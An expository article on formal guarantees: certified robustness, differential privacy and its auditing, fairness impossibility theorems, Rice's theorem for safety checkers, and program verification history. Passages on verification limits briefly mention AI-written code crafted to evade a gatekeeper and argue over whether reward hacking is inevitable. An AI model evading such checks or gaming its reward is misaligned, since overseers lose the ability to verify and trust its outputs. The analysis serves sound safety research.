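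The proof is easiest with two labels. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker who changes the image shifts the cloud of copies, but the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. We know nothing else about the classifier, so we have to assume the worst case, which is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with "dog" on the side the cloud is moving towards. After a change of size d, this classifier labels a copy "cat" with probability Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ is the share of the standard normal distribution below a given point. With σ = 0.5, that probability is 75% at d = 0.3 and falls to 50% at d = 0.64. Any other classifier that labels 90% of the original copies "cat" gives the shifted copies that label at least as often. Since the worst-case classifier is also consistent with what we know, nobody can prove a radius larger than 0.64 from the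 same information.

This guarantee requires extra computation and carries a small risk of error. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so we have to estimate it from a sample. Suppose σ = 0.5, we want 99.9% confidence, and every noisy copy gets the same label. The largest radius we can claim is about 1.2 with 1,000 copies and about 1.9 with 100,000. The guarantee also applies only to the vote among noisy copies, so anyone who relies on it has to run the classifier thousands of times for each image.

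In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reached 71% at radius 0.5. They cleaned the noisy copies with an off-the-shelf image-generating model and passed the results to an ordinary off-the-shelf classifier. Because the theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, progress in ordinary image recognition raised the certified score too.

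Choosing the noise level is still a compromise, since stronger noise allows larger radii but destroys detail. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) use a second smoothed network to set the level for each image. On ImageNet this raised certified accuracy by 17.1% at radius 1 and took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still lists smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for the ℓ2 norm.

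*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a far larger jump on CIFAR-10, from 29% for the best earlier method in its comparison to 81%, at a radius of 3 in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of all pixel changes). Its calculation replaces the network with a linear approximation around each image, which the original theorem does not need, so the two percentages may not reflect equally strong certificates.

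### Would an attacker keep to the rules?

Gilmer and colleagues looked at more than fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them: the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε. They searched for a real product or service whose attackers would have to follow these rules and found no compelling case. For example, people who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind, and spammers design their images from scratch.

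The standard example in the literature was a stop sign with subtle markings that make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car must cope with missing signs anyway.

The norm is also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but for most images it is a large change in all of these norms. Robustness within one norm also may not protect against other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known defence for handwritten-digit classifiers that nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. When they altered only the background pixels, leaving the digit easy to read, the defended model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also caused an error, usually within about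 six tries.

Their simplest attack is to submit unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on unmodified images makes this easier. The CIFAR-10 network certified at 2/255 in the table above gets about one such image in six wrong, so the attacker needs about six tries on average. Against the network certified at 8/255, the attacker needs only 2.3, even though that network's guarantee covers larger changes.

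Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this. He thought the ordinary test set was also a poor guide, because a deployed system faces attackers some of the time. Attackers look for mistakes that are easy to find and repeat, even if the inputs that cause them are rare in ordinary use. He would weight accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison he cites, one defended model was the better choice if attackers using the assumed method appeared at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice.

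Goodfellow also defended research on small changes as basic research. He and two colleagues had meant the norm-based problem as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. In the 2018 paper, he and his co-authors conceded that the best solutions mostly optimised the score directly and did not seem to carry over.

Certification solves the problem of defences that look strong until someone finds a better attack, but it doesn't make the ε-ball a realistic description of an attacker. Some researchers have responded by proving properties over other regions. The 2026 competition includes networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, with properties about the aircraft's situation. Another set of problems concerns small networks that classify questions to chatbots, such as whether the user is talking to a machine, and the region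 is a box around the numerical codes of many rewordings of one sentence. In a third set the camera moves, but the distances are unrealistically small, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Differential privacy

Privacy researchers also write ε, but for a different quantity. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-*differentially private* if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

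Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy.

*Randomised response*, an old survey technique, shows how this works. To answer an embarrassing question, each person secretly tosses a coin. After heads they tell the truth. After tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is yes therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0.

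Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone's true answer is yes. After hearing "yes", the observer should raise that to 43%. The answer can at most triple the odds, whatever else the observer knows and however much computing power they have. If the person answers again with fresh tosses, the two answers together can multiply the odds by up to 9, and ε doubles. Privacy losses add up in this way, so an organisation can set a total privacy budget and divide it among many questions.

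The researchers can still estimate q, the share of people whose true answer is yes. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + q/2, so if 35% say "yes", the estimate for q is 20%. The coin tosses make this estimate less precise, and the researchers would need almost six times as many people to match the precision of a survey in which everyone answered truthfully.

Differential privacy limits what others can learn from a person's participation, not everything they can learn about that person. If a study finds that smoking causes disease, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not the smoker took part in it.

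### Training a model privately

A trained model can leak records too, because it may memorise some of its training data. The usual remedy is to train it with private gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, the change to the model's parameters that would reduce its error on the batch fastest. Private gradient descent computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that are longer than a limit C. It adds these up, adds random noise in proportion to C, and then updates the model. The limit caps how far any one example can move the model, and the noise hides a movement of that size. An accounting method adds up the privacy loss over all the steps.

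*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how a team at Google trained a language model of one billion parameters this way from the start. It was the largest openly released model of its kind at the time. In each of 100,000 steps, the team added noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 × C to every parameter. Over a billion parameters, the noise has a total length of about 19,000 × C. It would overwhelm the contribution of a batch of 1,000 text sequences, which is at most 1,000 × C. The team used about 518,000 sequences per batch. Partly to reduce the computation that such large batches require, it shortened each sequence to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

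The result has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. With ε = 2, one sequence can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 7.4, apart from δ. The cost in quality is easy to see in the scores, in per cent:

| | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
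| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the training data and recipe of an older generation, Gemma 2. The team compares VaultGemma's quality to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measures how much of a model's text is factually correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averages 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2.

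The team also tested whether the model repeats its training text. They gave it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The model reproduced none of these continuations, even allowing for small differences, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of its training data.

### Whose data does the guarantee protect?

In the coin survey each person contributes one record, so the choice of what to protect is obvious. VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team packed short documents together and split long ones, so a sequence may contain several documents or part of one. VaultGemma's training mixture also included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

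If a document is split across seven sequences, removing each one can change the odds by a factor of up to e², so removing all seven can change them by up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and δ grows as well. The real effect may be much smaller, but the theorem's guarantee is now weak. For a person whose name and address appear on a hundred web pages, it provides practically no protection.

The guarantee could instead apply to each person. By the same rule, guaranteeing ε = 2 for someone whose data appears in 100 sequences requires ε = 0.02 for each sequence, which means far more noise or far more data. A per-person guarantee also requires knowing which sequences belong to whom. Web pages seldom include this information, and the person whose secret a page reveals is often not its author.

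Researchers also disagree about which stage of training to protect. Many developers start with a model trained without privacy protection and add protection only when adapting it to sensitive data. This takes less compute and loses less quality. *VaultGemma* objects that it "can create a false sense of security", because the protection covers only the data from the last stage. The model may already have memorised personal details from the web.

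### Testing a claimed ε

Nobody can read ε off a finished model. But experiments can show that a claimed ε is too low. In a *privacy audit*, the tester trains some models with a particular record and others without it, and then tries to tell which are which. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-private, every such test must satisfy

(true positive rate − δ) / (false positive rate) ≤ e^ε.

A test that does better than this refutes the claim.

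Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a new training method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its inventors reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, about thirty times better than the state of the art. The auditors took one digit, gave it a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner, and trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without. They guessed that a model had been trained on the digit if its error on that digit was below a threshold they had fixed beforehand using other models.

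The auditors guessed "seen" for 4,922 of the models that had seen the digit and for 174 that had not. If ε were 0.21, as claimed, a test with 174 false alarms should have correctly identified no more than about 216 models. After allowing generously for chance, the auditors concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

The software divided each example's influence by the batch size before the inventors' code limited it, and the code then divided by the batch size again when it set the noise. With batches of 4,096, this made the noise 4,096 times too small. The inventors accepted the finding and began to correct the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other private training code. They could have refuted the claim with 99% confidence using 1,000 models, in about eight hours on one graphics processor.

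Even if the digit had not revealed a difference between the models, the claim could still have been false, because another record might have revealed one. The copying test on VaultGemma has the same limitation. It would have revealed gross memorisation, but passing it doesn't show that ε is 2.

Training even 1,000 copies of a large language model is infeasible. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes an audit that needs only one run, in which the auditor includes or leaves out many test records at random and then guesses which ones the model saw. Modern privacy software chains many components together, and when it fails an audit of its output alone, the result doesn't show which component is faulty. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) therefore proposes tests that look partly inside the software.

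### Why privacy reached deployment first

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* calls differential privacy the de facto standard for sharing private data and points to a public registry of its deployments. Certified robustness has nothing comparable. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) applied randomised smoothing to commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and others, but only as an experiment. Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that certification still isn't ready for meaningful real-world use, partly because practitioners lack clear criteria for judging the methods and users may expect too much from the word "guaranteed".

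A privacy proof covers a whole procedure, so an organisation can prove the property once and apply the procedure to any data. Because a robustness certificate covers only one input, each new photograph needs its own, and the verifier may run out of time before it finds one.

Robustness claims are easier to check than privacy claims. A single altered image can refute a claim that a classifier is robust, and if the network is small enough, a verifier can prove or refute the claim. Nobody can confirm the ε claimed for a differentially private system by watching it run. Privacy guarantees are still more widely used, so ease of checking has not decided which guarantees people adopt.

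Differential privacy and certified robustness differ most in whether the proven property is worth having. Differential privacy holds whatever method the attacker uses, even if the attacker knows everything except the protected record. A robustness certificate helps only if the attacker stays within the chosen norm and radius, and real attackers have little reason to. A certified classifier is also less accurate on the ordinary images it handles every day.

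Differential privacy works most easily for statistics about many people who each supply one record, because the noise hardly affects the totals and it is clear whom the guarantee protects. Language models have neither advantage. The guarantee leaves VaultGemma about five years behind models trained without it, and people in its training data can't tell how well they are protected unless they know how many sequences they appear in.

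## What do impossibility theorems rule out?

A certified image classifier and a private language model both lose some accuracy in exchange for a guarantee. For some combinations of properties that people want, researchers have proved that no system can have them all. They have also proved that, for many properties, no procedure can check every system correctly. People often think these theorems rule out more than they do.

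### Equal precision and equal error rates

COMPAS is a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were roughly true of the same data, so the dispute was about which property to target.

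Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both could be true. Her argument uses three measures:

- *precision* (PPV), the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend;
- the *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk rating;
- the *false-negative rate* (FNR), the share of people who reoffend but have a low-risk rating.

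*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) explains that precision measures how often an outcome occurs among cases that received the same decision, while error rates measure how often a decision is made among cases with the same outcome.

The *base rate* p is the share of a group that reoffends. In a group of n people, pn reoffend, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR)pn of them as high-risk. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)n people who don't reoffend gives

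FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a program has a precision of 0.8 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 50 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The false-positive rate is three times as high in the first group. If the false-positive and false-negative rates were instead 0.2 in both groups, the program would wrongly flag 150 people in the second group, and its precision there would drop to 57%.

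All three measures can be equal if the base rates are equal, if the program never flags anyone wrongly (which makes both false-positive rates zero), or if it is wrong every time it flags someone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar theorem about risk scores at about the same time. Its only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false-negative rates were equal for both groups, the false-positive rate would have to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false-negative rate for Black defendants, which raises the ratio further.

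The consequences depend on how a court uses the rating. If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, people in the example's first group who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.6 months more than those in the second group who would not have reoffended. The theorem rules out a program that is equally fair by all three measures, but it doesn't help a court decide which measure to give up. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

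### What fairness researchers did next

One response was to stop asking for exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners usually accept small gaps between groups. For example, with the base rates in the COMPAS data, a hypothetical program could have a precision of 82% for Black defendants and 78% for white ones, and false-negative rates of 22% and 18%. Its false-positive rates would then be 17.8% and 14.8%, so no gap would exceed 4 points. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.25, the same precision and false-negative rates would leave a gap of more than 9 points in false-positive rates. Bell and colleagues also searched for such models in experiments on five real datasets, and concluded that fairness by several measures is much more achievable than people had believed.

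*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) uses optimisation to adjust a trained model's decisions so that they come as close as possible to satisfying three conflicting definitions of fairness at once.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed, since people may change their behaviour in response to a classifier. Equalising the base rates only in the data is riskier. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues did this with hiring data. The groups appeared to have reached parity on the usual measures, but audit-study data still showed a gap of about 10%. The paper describing the study reports several fairness measures for every dataset, because a single measure can hide the trade-off.

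According to *The Pokémon Theorem*, a preprint by Smola and Smola (2026), a longer list of measures doesn't solve the problem. They prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another. For instance, if two groups have the same average income but a different spread, a criterion that compares averages would miss the difference, while one that compares spreads would catch it. The theorem holds even when the base rates are equal, but it counts every comparison between the groups as a fairness criterion, including those nobody cares about. It rules out a finite list that detects every possible difference, and what most people mean by fairness requires much less than that.

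### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that three other attractive properties conflict. Their definitions are strict:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- People *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

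Suppose system A predicts whether programs eventually finish. A program G runs A on G itself, then loops forever if A outputs "finishes" and finishes at once if A outputs anything else. If A is accurate, it can't output "finishes" for G, because that would make the prediction false. So G finishes. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof and conclude that G finishes, but A can never output that answer.

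This short version assumes that A always replies and doesn't randomise, but a longer construction removes both assumptions. Training a new version of A to handle G doesn't help, since someone can write another such program for the new version.

Allowing some error doesn't remove the conflict either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that attaches probabilities to its answers, where each probability has to be within 25 percentage points of the truth. If the system always replies, it has to say "don't know" about some program that provably finishes with a probability of at least 99%.

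The theorem doesn't show that humans have an ability that machines lack, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it does. A second system that assumes A is accurate could correctly say that G finishes. The same trick also works on people, since nobody can truthfully say that a program will finish if it loops forever whenever they say so. The problems in the proofs all involve the system's own answers, so the theorem doesn't rule out a trusted, accurate system that matches people on ordinary problems.

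### Why no checker works for every program

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually finishes. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to almost any question about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide any non-trivial semantic property for every program. A property is *semantic* if it concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't.

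The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve Turing's problem. Take the property "never opens the safe", where opening the safe stands for any forbidden action. A program that runs forever without doing anything visible has this property. Let q be a program that opens the safe. Now, for any program M and input w, write a new program that does two things:

1. Run M on w without any visible effect.
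2. If M finishes, do what q does.

The new program is safe exactly when M never finishes on w. We could therefore use a checker that was always right about safety to determine whether M finishes on w, and Turing proved that no checker can do that for every M and w. The same construction works for other properties. If the silent program lacks the property, we choose q to be a program that has it.

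The theorem excludes a checker that accepts any program, always gives a verdict and is never wrong. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, although this may be hard even for a short one. Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10^18, but they have no proof, so nobody can certify the program.

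### Rulebooks and complexity

In an unreviewed preprint, Pérez-Acle asks which verdicts a gatekeeper can support with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He acknowledges that the paper's ingredients are classical. Watching any unsafe program for long enough will reveal a forbidden action, which proves the program unsafe. But watching can't show that a program will stay safe, and no fixed set of rules for checking evidence can certify every safe program.

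Two other requirements are harder still, because neither compliance nor violation always leaves finite evidence. The first is that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. Two reports that agree so far may differ later, and a report that has stopped looks the same as one that is slow. The second is that a program must eventually answer every request. Answering one request doesn't guarantee an answer to the next, and a long silence may still end in an answer.

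He also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook does not certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, the search never succeeds and the safe stays closed. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

A time limit makes these properties checkable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. A gatekeeper that is always right therefore needs roughly the whole time limit to check such a program.

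Programs like this are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of those whose behaviour he could determine were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. But we can infer little from random programs about code written by a capable AI, and nothing about code written by one that is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

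Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a different limit, also in an unreviewed preprint. Hasan considers records of an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow, and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant records above a certain *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

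His theorem supports only the narrower conclusion that, for large n, a verifier can't prove the combined statement "this record is compliant and its complexity is more than n". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the record. That program's length grows only with log n, so the record's complexity would be far below n, which contradicts the statement.

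The obstacle is proving that the record is complex. Compliance alone may be easy to prove. If the policy is a speed limit, for example, a verifier can read the speed in any record, however complex the rest is. Hasan's broader conclusion about compliance therefore doesn't follow from his theorem.

### Ways round Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must handle any program, so designers can avoid it by restricting the programs. An image classifier like those in the verification competition performs a fixed number of steps on inputs from a finite set, so its properties are decidable, and verifiers fail only because they run out of time. Time can still be a serious obstacle, because a machine with just 100 bits of memory has about 10^30 possible states.

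Another option is a checker that rejects some safe programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, accepts only programs it can prove safe. If it rejects a safe program, the programmer has to rewrite it. How many safe programs a checker rejects depends on its rule. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule on every possible machine in a simple model. The rule accepted a machine only if no part of it could perform the forbidden action. It never accepted an unsafe machine, but it accepted only 72% of the safe machines with three states and 47% of those with five.

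Programmers can also supply a proof with each program, which is called *proof-carrying code*. The gatekeeper then only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. Hasan recommends the same for AI outputs, and some proposals for guaranteeing the safety of whole AI systems depend on it. But attaching proofs doesn't make more statements provable, so the gatekeeper still rejects a safe program if nobody can find a proof that it accepts.

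Pérez-Acle suggests changing the requirement so that a program complies by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. After that, nothing the program does can undo its compliance. But a program can publish the statement and then open the safe, so the new property may not be worth having, even though it is easier to check.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

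Even a perfect checker needs a target, and people may disagree about it. In the peer-reviewed paper *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much agents must communicate to agree. In his model, N human and artificial agents consider M objectives. Each objective is a score from 0 to 1 that depends on which of D possible situations is the real one. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other on each objective.

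Nayebi proves that in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

The formula alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. With a million objectives, two agents and ε = 0.01, it gives about 27 million bits, roughly the size of a digital photo, if we ignore the unknown constant factor. The number of bits becomes impossibly large if the number of objectives is exponentially large. For example, a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 possible situations, and people might need a separate objective for each one. Nayebi considers this possibility, but the theorem doesn't show that human values require that many objectives.

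He has stronger bounds for narrower classes of methods. One of these bounds also grows in proportion to D, which can be enormous. Another applies to agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents disagree only about something that happens once in a million cases, they may need about a million samples to notice.

Nayebi infers from bounds like these that *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designers didn't want, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The sampling bound shows that a limited number of tests can miss rare situations in which the score is wrong, but whether a trained system will find and exploit those situations depends on the system.

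Nayebi also proves that the agents can eventually reach agreement. For agents with limited computing power, his method's guarantee is useless in practice, because even two agents with one objective might need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. That number of steps is an upper limit for his method, and a faster method may exist. He recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and testing most heavily where mistakes would be dangerous, and he designed his five-objective corrigible agent with this in mind. Agreement is also a limited target, because agents can agree on an expected score that is wrong.

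### Can anyone write down everything they want?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a formal objective for a general-purpose AI will inevitably differ from what its developers intend. Human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases undecided. People disagree about what counts as truthful or ethical, and even one person's choices are often inconsistent. Developers can train a model to predict human preferences instead of writing them down, but that model learns from limited data and makes its own errors.

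These reasons for expecting a gap don't amount to a theorem. A proof would need a formal definition of intent, which Maier and colleagues think nobody can give. Their conclusion is hard to dispute as a claim about everything a developer wants. It is harder to determine how much damage the gap does.

Their answer relies on theorems about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. Suppose candidate systems have true values spread evenly from 0 to 10. A test measures 999 in 1,000 of them correctly but overrates the rest by random amounts between 1,000 and 2,000. The best scorer among 10 candidates has a true value of about 9 on average, because so few candidates rarely include one with a large error. Among 10,000 candidates, the best scorer almost certainly ranks first because of a large error, and its true value averages only about 5. If the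 test's errors were never larger than 0.1, choosing from more candidates would raise the best scorer's average true value.

In the cases mathematicians have studied, the outcome mostly depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme true values. If they are, optimising the measure harder can make the real result worse without limit. Maier and colleagues consider this the plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems. But they also say that nobody can know how the errors are distributed, so their view is a judgement and not a consequence of the theorems. Another difficulty is that the theorems compare the measure with a true utility function, and the paper argues that people rarely have a coherent one.

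The argument is strongest against a plan to write down everything people want and then optimise it as hard as possible, and much weaker against a narrow specification. For example, differential privacy leaves out almost everything a hospital wants from its research, but it can still limit what a published statistic reveals about a patient.

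## Does a proof about a model hold for the system that runs?

Even a narrow specification describes a mathematical object, and a proof about that object can fail to hold for the software. Auditors of Backpropagation Clipping found that its privacy theorem was sound but its code added far too little noise. Computer scientists argued about this gap between proof and software long before AI researchers had to, because some of them hoped to prove ordinary programs correct.

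Tony Hoare described that hope in 1969. A retrospective column in Communications of the ACM quotes his prediction that, once people had proved the program, its compiler and the hardware correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit confidence in the results. (A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for the machine.)

### The dispute over program verification

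De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a written proof isn't enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work, and find mistakes along the way. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map lasted eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Later, American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the Americans.

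De Millo and his co-authors thought that proofs about programs would never get this treatment, because nobody wants to read a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program. They also pointed out that no formal proof can cover the step from an informal wish to a formal specification. They feared that people who believed a program couldn't fail would leave out its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program.

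The journal printed a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport as a rebuttal, but he had written it to protest that the journal's publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, accepted algorithms for publication without any argument that they worked. He did disagree with the paper, and later wrote that the three had made some excellent observations but had set up a false choice between engineering that ignores verification and the view of its most naive supporters.

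*Proof assistants*, programs that check every step of a formal proof, offered an answer to the social argument. One of them, Isabelle, relies on a small logical core, so people can examine the core closely instead of reading every proof. The column in Communications of the ACM grants that proofs need a social process but says that tools like Isabelle can confine it to the core. Researchers have also verified systems large and flexible enough for real tasks, which De Millo and colleagues had believed impossible. An Australian team used Isabelle to verify seL4, the kernel (innermost part) of an operating system, and CompCert is a verified compiler for the C language.

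Better proof checking doesn't help if the specification describes the wrong thing. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) begins with an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack in October 1960. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. According to Smith, the designers' model of the world had left out the moon, so a proof that the program met its specification would probably have left it out too.

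He separates a program's relationship to a model of the world from that model's relationship to the world. A correctness proof deals only with the first. He therefore wanted to call it a proof of "relative consistency", since it shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree.

A program and its specification can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the specification of a factoring program requires it to take C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. A program that returns 1 and 14 when given 14 provably meets it. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Smith still thinks proofs are useful, because trying to write one forces people to state their model and often exposes mistakes like these.

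The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that people can verify an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is part of a physical process. We know how physical things behave only from experience, so he concluded that no proof can guarantee what the computer will do.

Ten researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee about physical hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had claimed it. He also denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to people who pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

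The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the quarrel in the same year in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and noted that Fetzer's argument would apply equally to all applied mathematics. Engineers calculate a bridge's stresses even though nobody can prove that it will stand. A theorem about a model applies to the real thing to the extent that the model fits, and for computers the fit is unusually good because people designed them to behave like the model. Barwise thought the fit was much worse for the rest of the system. He considered the solar system "a piece of cake" compared with an air-traffic control system, which can be shown to work only by modelling its users and everything that might happen around them.

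By this point the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Fetzer accepted proofs that depend on assumptions about the machine, and most of his critics claimed nothing stronger. Later researchers collected evidence on how often those assumptions fail in practice.

### Bugs in verified software

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. The method works only if every test program has a single correct meaning. Csmith therefore has to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined, and its programs must not depend on the outcome of 52 others for which the standard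 allows several results.

In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a five-line function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert had bugs too, and some made it silently produce wrong code, but these were in parts that nobody had proved correct. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, quotes the testers' finding that the rest of CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in every other compiler's middle end, the stage that rewrites a program to make it faster. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time.

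This is strong evidence that the proof helped, since the same tests found errors everywhere else. The evidence covers only the part of C that Csmith could write, which at the time excluded text strings, recursion and decimal fractions, among other things. Yang and colleagues also warn that a verified compiler is only as good as its formal description of C and of the machine, which people can get wrong too.

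Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, depend more heavily on things outside the proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients incorrect results. All 16 occurred because assumptions that the verified parts relied on did not hold.

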